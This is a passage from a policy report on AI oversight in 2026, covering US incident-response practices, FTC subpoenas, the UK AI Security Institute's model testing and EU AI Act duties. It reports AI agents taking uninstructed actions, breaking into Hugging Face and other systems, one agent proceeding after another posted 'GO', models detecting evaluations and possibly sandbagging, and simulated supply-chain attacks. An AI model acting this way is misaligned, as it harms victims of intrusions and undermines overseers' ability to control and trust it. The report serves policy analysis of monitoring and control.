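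Clayton has said that the group will examine existing law and consider what Congress could add. He cited finance as a model, where the Federal Reserve and the SEC worked with the industry to develop ways of measuring risk. Those regulators can inspect and punish firms, but no one has announced such powers for the Force.

### Ten practices for handling incidents

Federal work on AI incidents had begun before the summer. In their 14 May presentation, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) traced it to the AI Action Plan of 2025, which called for adding AI to the government's existing incident response plans. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

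The agencies defined an "SI control incident" as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set to define the task or to keep humans in control. They defined a "near-miss" as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

| Stage | Practice | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls | Give agents only the access they need, and assume they will find mistakes in the setup |
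| | 2. Get staff ready | Hold drills, and start a run only when leaders accept the risk |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Watch the model's reasoning and outputs as well as the network |
| | 4. Protect the monitors | Keep agents away from logs, and attack the monitors to test them |
| Respond | 5. Preserve evidence | Keep model weights, logs and rejected actions |
| | 6. Stop the activity | Shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones and cancel exposed credentials |
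| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Work with those affected | Notify every compromised party and share timelines |
| | 9. Notify the government | Meet legal duties first, then report voluntarily to CAISI and the NSA |
| | 10. Inform the public | Publish information where appropriate or required |

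Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident is caused by the AI system itself and need not involve hacking. National Law Review lists the agencies' other examples, which include unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders.

The word "uninstructed" excludes actions that an agent takes because its operator or an attacker directed it to. If criminals hide commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies do not count this as a control incident. The exclusion suits a definition meant to track agents that depart from their task, but it may be hard to apply. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, then continued after another agent posted "GO". Considered alone, the first agent was arguably instructed. Because the definition covers "one or more" agents, investigators can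 treat the whole group as one source.

Anthropic's cases probably meet the definition too. Claude had instructions to attack, but only within an exercise, and the agencies' examples include exploiting a weakness caused by human error. On this reading, a developer could not avoid the definition by showing that its own staff had caused the weakness.

Several of the practices correspond to mistakes OpenAI made. After an outage in early July, it rebuilt the affected system and restarted its tests, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet. The seventh practice is meant to prevent such early restarts. The unauthorised activity that a team noticed in late May would have counted as at least a near-miss. If OpenAI had reported it under the ninth practice, CAISI and the NSA could have known about it weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

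The agencies can't require any of this. Frances Green of the law firm Epstein Becker Green expects the practices to become a benchmark anyway, because courts, insurers and business customers need some way to judge whether a developer acted reasonably. A benchmark would put pressure on companies after an incident, when someone sues or a contract comes up for renewal. It would do less to give the government early warning, since near-misses rarely produce a victim who could sue.

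### The FTC's subpoenas

The government was using compulsory powers at the same time. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

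Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

A subpoena lets the FTC compel a company to hand over its records, a power CAISI has never had. But the FTC's powers here concern unfair or deceptive practices, so they suit questions such as whether a company misled customers about its safeguards. They are a poor fit for deciding whether a research model is too dangerous to keep running, especially if no customer ever uses it.

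The investigation may also discourage voluntary reporting. A company that reports a near-miss to CAISI might reasonably worry that the FTC will later ask for the report. The October practices recommend openness but cannot guarantee protection. Ferguson now leads the FTC's investigation and also sits on the task force that coordinates the government's relations with the industry.

### Can competitors agree to be careful?

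On 12 September Amodei called for slower development of frontier models, to leave more time for safety work and independent evaluation. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also expressed support. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that their leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press described the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

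US antitrust law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. Customers benefit when developers compete to release better models, so a joint delay could count as a restriction even if every company wanted more time for safety. The subscribers would still have to prove an agreement, and executives who say similar things in public have not necessarily made one.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The two may have had different kinds of work in mind. Companies can share a method for containing agents and still decide separately when to release their models, so such sharing is fairly easy to defend under antitrust law. An agreement that each company will stop training if the others do is much riskier, and it would also slow development the most.

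The Accord falls mostly on the safer side of this line, since its signatories agreed to meet about standards and did not promise to delay anything. But Trump's signature does not by itself exempt them from antitrust law. If a shared standard were strict enough to hold back one company's model, a competitor or customer could challenge the standard. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which conversations are legally safe without giving them a general licence to coordinate.

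### The argument over self-policing

On 14 September, Trump argued against new rules, saying that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies and that more restrictions could help China. In August he had complained that members of Congress wanted to regulate the industry "out of business", according to Business Standard's *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. The Accord adds the argument that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely and in a way that earns public trust. Zuckerberg called the Accord a significant step because every major American developer had now committed to several layers of review.

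The year's events support part of this case. The June export order and the FTC's subpoenas show that officials can act against a developer without a new AI law. Companies can also change their controls faster than Congress can write a statute, and they understand their own systems better than any agency does. Anthropic's review is probably the best example of self-policing, because the company found and published break-ins that the victims it reached had not noticed.

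Critics reply that nobody could have made Anthropic do it. The day after Trump's remarks, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to pass legislation on oversight, security and transparency. They wrote that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had called in July for mandatory independent testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents.

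The critics have the stronger argument on disclosure. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI knew who was responsible, Anthropic started its review because of OpenAI's announcement, and outside researchers first revealed the agents' posts on the German wiki. The companies were fairly open once they began looking, but a victim or an outsider had to prompt them. Existing criminal law does not solve this problem, because prosecutors cannot investigate an intrusion that neither the victim nor the developer has noticed.

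The evidence is less clear on whether compulsory audits would have prevented the break-ins. OpenAI had working monitoring tools and staff who saw early signs, but it failed to connect them. An outside auditor might have caught that failure, but only by examining how the company ran internal experiments as well as how it prepared products for release.

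## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) mostly tests models from American companies. It has no legal power to demand access, so it has always depended on the companies' consent. By the end of 2025, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In September 2026, the White House asked two of the companies to delay AISI's access.

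### From Bletchley Park to a security institute

In 2023 Britain had one leading AI laboratory, Google DeepMind in London, and it belonged to an American company. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak still wanted Britain to have a say in how the technology developed. His government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce and began hiring researchers. On 1 and 2 November he hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed to let governments test their next models before release. Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute.

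AISI reported that by February 2024 it had hired 23 more researchers and started testing unreleased models, and that by May it had more than 30 technical staff and had announced an office in San Francisco, near the developers.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The testers' daily work probably changed little, since hacking and chemical and biological weapons had been their priorities from the start.

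AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that AISI has a budget of about £66 million a year, out of £240 million the government allocated in 2025, and more than 100 technical staff. Many of them took a pay cut to leave companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

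CAISI, by comparison, gets about $10 million a year in regular funding. In June 2026, officials told it to stop publishing its assessments, as Hindustan Times reported, while AISI kept publishing test results for American models through the summer and autumn.

### What AISI can and cannot compel

AISI can't make a developer hand over a model, answer questions or delay a release. It works through voluntary agreements, which have grown broader. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it began working with Microsoft on tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It also works with OpenAI and Anthropic on the security of their models.

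British ministers have promised an AI law for more than two years. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to place "requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, an opinion article, says that a draft bill was due by the end of 2024, but that neither the bill nor a promised consultation had appeared by spring 2026. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) notes that the government's programme for the new session of Parliament, announced in May, contained no AI bill.

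Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, just before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their runaway agents. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". The bill most readily available for this is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. It would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and extend the rules to data centres. Narayan said ministers would amend it to cover AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

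Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, told ITPro that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). She said that even the reporting duty might apply only to the hospitals and utilities that an agent attacks. The announced plans would indeed not oblige developers to submit models for testing.

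A private member's bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September goes much further. Drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, it would ban artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill's definition covers a system that could seriously damage Britain's security because it can neutralise or get around the human authorities. Officials could hardly enforce the ban without tests like those AISI runs. But the bill lacks government support and, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, was unlikely to make much progress beyond its second reading, scheduled for 13 November.

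As of early December 2026, Britain has no law that requires testing before release. Ministers have some reason to hesitate, because a developer that had to submit its models might give AISI the minimum or launch later in Britain than elsewhere, and the US government might object on its behalf. But after two years of delay, AISI still has no legal right to access a model if a company or a foreign government refuses.

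### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's best-known evaluation is of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first released only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. AISI tested the model with capture-the-flag tasks and simulated networks.

The capture-the-flag tasks came in four grades: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. The model attempted them five times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run on the two easier grades and up to 50 million on the two harder ones. It succeeded on the expert tasks 73% of the time. No model had completed any expert task before April 2025.

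The first simulated network, "The Last Ones", tests a 32-step attack on a company, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed the whole attack in three of them and averaged 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The averages hide something. Three complete attacks account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed in total, so its seven failed attempts averaged

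(220 − 96) / 7 ≈ 18 steps

That is only slightly further than Opus 4.6 usually got. Most of the newer model's lead came from the three runs it completed.

Ten attempts are also too few to measure the model's success rate precisely. With three successes in ten, the true rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 65%, at 95% confidence. But an attacker can retry after a failure. If the true rate were 30%, five attempts would produce at least one complete takeover about 83% of the time.

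The second network, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI cautioned that the failure is weak evidence about the model's skill with industrial systems, because the model got stuck among the network's ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial equipment.

AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and had already given it access to the network. The test networks were undefended, which made them easier to attack than most real ones, but the model was still improving when it reached the token limit.

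In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The improvement on "The Last Ones" could be due to chance. If both versions were equally good, the newer one would still beat the older by three or more successes about 13% of the time. The result on "Cooling Tower" is stronger evidence of progress, because no model had completed that network before.

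By then AISI had no harder networks left to test models on. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI was already building new ones with active defences. These should show whether a model can avoid detection and cope with a security team that responds. That matters far more to a well-run bank than how many steps a model can complete undisturbed.

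### The trend in hacking ability

A single evaluation goes out of date within months, so AISI also tracks changes in the length of tasks that models can complete by themselves, measured by how long a human expert would need. A model that can reliably do four-hour tasks can keep a long piece of work on course, though it isn't necessarily fast.

AISI first found that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models included, the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The difference compounds quickly:

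- doubling every eight months multiplies the length by 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in a year;
- doubling every five months multiplies it by 2^(12/5), or about 5.3.

These figures come from a narrow set of hacking tasks and depend on how many tokens the testers allow. They do not predict how many real attacks will succeed. But other AISI results show a similar trend. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of the simulated networks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second only weeks later. AISI also found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models on hacking by four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

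Signs of the trend have appeared outside the laboratory. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps British organisations defend their networks, received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of the rise may be because victims have learned to recognise such attacks.

Safeguards have also improved, though from a low base. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for the next, about a 40-fold increase. They still bypassed the safeguards of every system they tested. In February 2026, AISI described an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the time experts needed may overstate how well the safeguards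 protect against misuse.

### Models that notice the test

Interpreting AISI's results relies on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Good behaviour in that test is therefore weak evidence of how the model would act if it thought nobody was checking.

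Measurements of ability have a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, summarises Anthropic's view that a model might do this on a human's instructions or by its own choice, for example to improve its chances of release. The possibility of sandbagging makes failures, such as the first result on "Cooling Tower", harder to interpret, but it can't explain a success, so AISI's finding that Mythos Preview can take over a simulated network stands.

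Greater realism might help, but it is risky, as AISI learned in July 2026 when agents it had given internet access acted against real people and organisations. On 28 July, staff noticed unusual data leaving AISI's systems, and they found 19 unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

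AISI stopped the tests and published a technical report a week later. Internet access is no longer standard in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A closed network is safer for outsiders but may make it easier for a model to guess that it is in a test.

### Where the findings go

AISI shares its findings with developers first, in time for them to fix weaknesses before release, and some of the findings later appear in the developers' published safety documents. AISI has also tested the internal monitors that developers use to watch their own agents, which an ordinary review of a finished product would not cover.

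The NCSC turns the findings into advice. After the Mythos Preview evaluation, AISI pointed organisations to the NCSC's Cyber Essentials scheme, which covers basics such as installing software updates promptly and controlling who can log in. This advice is sensible because the model had shown it could break into poorly protected systems. The two bodies have published joint guidance on using AI for defence, and Narayan has asked them to work out how to contain agents that escape control.

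AISI advises ministers privately and sometimes warns them publicly. On 30 November Burnham's office released AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). In it, AISI warned that AI might soon improve faster than people's ability to control it, though it said it was "highly uncertain" about this. AISI also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

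The letter, as summarised by Inc. Russia (2026), warns that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. This directly affects AISI's work, because testing before public release then comes too late or never happens. AISI plans to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks on monitoring, risk management and openness about automated research, which developers would also be free to ignore.

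AISI publishes scores, methods and its testing software, Inspect, which anyone can use. It does not publish everything, and its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements. It also does not recommend policy in its reports. Avoiding recommendations probably helps it keep the companies' trust, but it leaves ministers to decide how to respond to worrying results.

### The international network

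In November 2024, AISI and its counterparts launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Like AISI and CAISI, the network has dropped "safety" from its name, and it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

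The members run joint exercises to find out whether testers in different countries get comparable results. One in July 2025 tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. These exercises are useful because a small difference in method, such as the token limit, can change a score considerably. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue drawing up best practice.

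AISI gets access to unreleased models from companies, since membership does not provide it, and shares findings more closely through agreements with single countries. The most important agreement, signed with its American counterpart in April 2024, provided for joint tests, staff exchanges and shared access to models, and led to the joint tests later that year. In 2026 AISI also agreed to share research findings with Australia's institute and issued a joint statement with Germany. Burnham has since offered AISI's expertise to other countries. For a government without its own access to American models, an AISI report may be the best independent evidence available.

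### Access that depends on Washington

The American export order of 12 June 2026, as worded, covered AISI, and the partial reopening on 26 June applied only to American companies and agencies. AISI therefore presumably had no access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, unless officials quietly made an exception. The interruption would have done limited damage, because AISI had attacked the safeguards before the launch and was testing Mythos 5 in late July.

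The September restrictions affected AISI's main work more directly, because they concerned models that were not yet public.

| Model | AISI's access before release |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Tested the safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested the model |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | The White House asked the companies to wait for American tests |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Tested a pre-release version |

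Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access, the first time it had excluded the institute from its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access, according to ITPro. Anthropic said at the launch that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible, Enikos reported in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. British officials quoted by the Financial Times saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

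Later that month, a British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House wanted American authorities to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models before AISI did (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, republished by Business Standard). According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, this was because the US government wanted to review the models and secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners.

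That reason has some merit, since wider access raises the risk of a leak and a government will want to protect its own networks first. But AISI has more money and staff than CAISI and may find weaknesses that American testers miss. If the two test in sequence, a developer eager to launch may leave AISI only a few days, or skip it. Testing jointly, as they did in 2024, would avoid the delay.

It is unclear whether the voluntary framework itself limits what developers may share abroad. Executive Order 14409 contains no such rule, and the White House has kept the framework's text secret. In practice, a request was enough to limit sharing, at least for Anthropic. A company that ignored such a request would have risked its relations with an administration that had already used export controls that summer, and it had no legal duty to AISI to cite in reply.

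On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would again get the most powerful models before release and had resumed testing with models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He had lobbied Washington for the change, according to the Telegraph, and he gave some of the credit to a recent meeting of ministers and technology executives with King Charles. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

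The companies' goodwill matters as much as Washington's. A tester that embarrasses a developer could lose its next model, and outsiders cannot see whether AISI softens or withholds findings to avoid this. Its published record suggests a fair amount of independence. On 28 September, while its access was in doubt, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. (Such an attack tampers with software that other people will install.)

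Britain could try to get more leverage. Stuart Harvey, head of the data company Datactics, told ITPro that the government should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. OpenAI and Google would be reluctant to lose British customers. But the condition would apply only to models that a company wants to sell in Britain, and it could not override an American export order. If the US government cut off access again, AISI could still test a model after its public release, as any customer can. British defenders would lose their head start, though, and AISI would probably lose access to the version with reduced safeguards, which shows what the model can really do.

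## Legal duties before release in the European Union and China

The European Union (EU) and China both place legal duties on companies before they release a model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them for serious dangers and report to a regulator, but the developers run the tests themselves and need no approval to launch. In China, a company cannot launch a public chatbot until officials accept its security assessment, which mostly concerns what the chatbot says.

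### Which models the AI Act covers

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order.

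The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above this threshold by June 2025. The Commission can also designate a model below it, for example because of the model's abilities or number of users. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite being above the threshold, but the burden is on the developer to show this. This flexibility partly makes up for computation being a weak measure of danger.

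The EU's list of dangers is longer than the one American and British testers use. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), developers must address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, and hacking, as well as harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

The Act covers every company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It exempts developers of open models from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. The American review framework, by contrast, does not cover open models.

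Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model usually takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model normally takes far less, so a person who does it will rarely have these duties.

### Turning the duties into a report

The Act states the duties in a few sentences. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the law. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

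| Duty in the AI Act | What signatories of the Code promise |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold | Adopt a written safety framework within four weeks of notifying |
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards | Test for hacking, weapons, loss of control and manipulation, normally with independent outside evaluators as well |
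| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Define acceptable levels of risk in advance, and go ahead only if the model stays within them |
| Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Secure the model and the hardware it runs on | Protect unreleased weights at least against outside criminals and insiders |

Signatories put most of this in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In the report, they describe the model, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and any findings by outside evaluators. They must also explain why they think the remaining risk is acceptable.

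Suppose a developer decides on 1 March 2027 to train a model well above the threshold and release it on 1 September. It must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it notifies the Commission that day, its safety framework is due by 12 April. The Model Report is not due until the day of release, and the Code allows up to 15 more business days for the full version if the developer files an interim one on time.

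The AI Office therefore learns about an upcoming model much earlier than American officials might, but it may not see the test results until the model is already available to customers. Under the voluntary American framework, officials can have the model itself for up to 30 days before it goes to trusted partners. The EU's advantage is its legal right to the information.

The Code also lets the developer choose most of the tests and set its own limits for acceptable risk. The developer does not have to use outside evaluators if it can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators.

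Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Commission replied that companies must follow the law whether or not they sign. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies, and can expect more questions.

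The Commission treats companies that sign the Code slightly differently from those that don't, though both face the same legal duties. It has promised signatories "increased trust" and plans to focus on whether they follow the Code. This rewards cooperation, but the criteria are public and any developer can sign.

### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to correct a violation or reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's site, reports a maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million, so it sets the maximum for the largest developers.

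The Office normally starts by asking the developer for information. If the answers are inadequate, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model in response to a warning from its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. A company that ignores such a request risks a fine.

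Withdrawal is the strongest of these powers, but it has limits. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a company can say it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model. He thinks it matters more to identify measures that could prevent the next incident, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has solved the problem. Withdrawing an open-weight model also does little about copies that people have already downloaded.

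A package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, has since delayed other parts of the Act. The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now begin in December 2027, or in August 2028 if the system is built into a regulated product. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, which examined the proposed amendments in May, concluded that the delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

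Staffing may be a bigger constraint than the law. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Britain's AISI, which has no enforcement powers, has more than 100 technical staff. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told AFP that the Office had nowhere near enough people for the risks it faces.

The Office can also use its right to test a model only if the model reaches Europe. The EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export order, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. A European fine would not help much if US law forbade the company from handing over the model. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency could test the majority of the most advanced models, a Commission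 spokesman said in Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is probably right because his firm represents developers in their dealings with the Office.

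Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies.

The safety questions covered security, independent outside evaluation, and how developers monitor models after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Office also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work. Virkkunen said models had become so advanced that evaluating them took great expertise and enough time.

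In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. According to Constantin's summary of the report, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. It isn't clear whether these were the August requests or new ones.

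This is the best evidence so far that the Act produces information a voluntary system would not. CAISI, by contrast, can only ask again when it finds a company's answer inadequate. The public has learned much less. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the rules had forced developers to give regulators information, but he declined to give details. By mid-October the Commission had not found any of these companies in violation or penalized any of them, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

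Enforcement is also politically risky because most of the developers that the AI Office supervises most closely are American. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July, Trump said the EU was "robbing" American companies and would face severe consequences. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of several campaign groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

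### Models that are still in the laboratory

Experts disagree about whether these powers apply to unreleased models. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around placing something on the market. An agent that breaks into a company during a test doesn't fit that framework well.

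The Commission says its rules for the most advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Regnier went further, saying the rules could be enforced "starting from the testing phase" against any developer that loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, argue that current rules do not cover research, testing and development. They were protesting against the EU's decision to shelve separate AI liability rules, which would have made it easier to hold developers responsible for harm.

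Some legal scholars take a middle position. They think that a developer preparing a model for the EU market must comply from the beginning, but that the Commission can enforce this only after launch. This reading would cover most flagship models, but not a research prototype that the developer never means to sell, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the law better, since a duty to reduce risks before release would mean little if it began on release day. But no court has ruled on that reading, and the law's wording gives companies a serious argument against it. The October investigation may be its first real test.

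### What counts as a "serious incident"

Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act calls an incident serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

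Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular use, such as a medical device, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* applies it to the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing public suggests a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. The remaining category is harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, then, agents can break into dozens of a company's servers without causing a serious incident.

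The Commission tries to fill the gap in its guidelines by adding serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", such as cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights out of a secure environment, including by the model itself. The Code also requires signatories to report when their model's involvement led to a serious breach. Signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

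LawAI argues that the guidelines and the Code cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. This makes sense, because the Code lists hacking by a model as a risk that developers must manage. But neither text binds a court.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July incidents before announcing them, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

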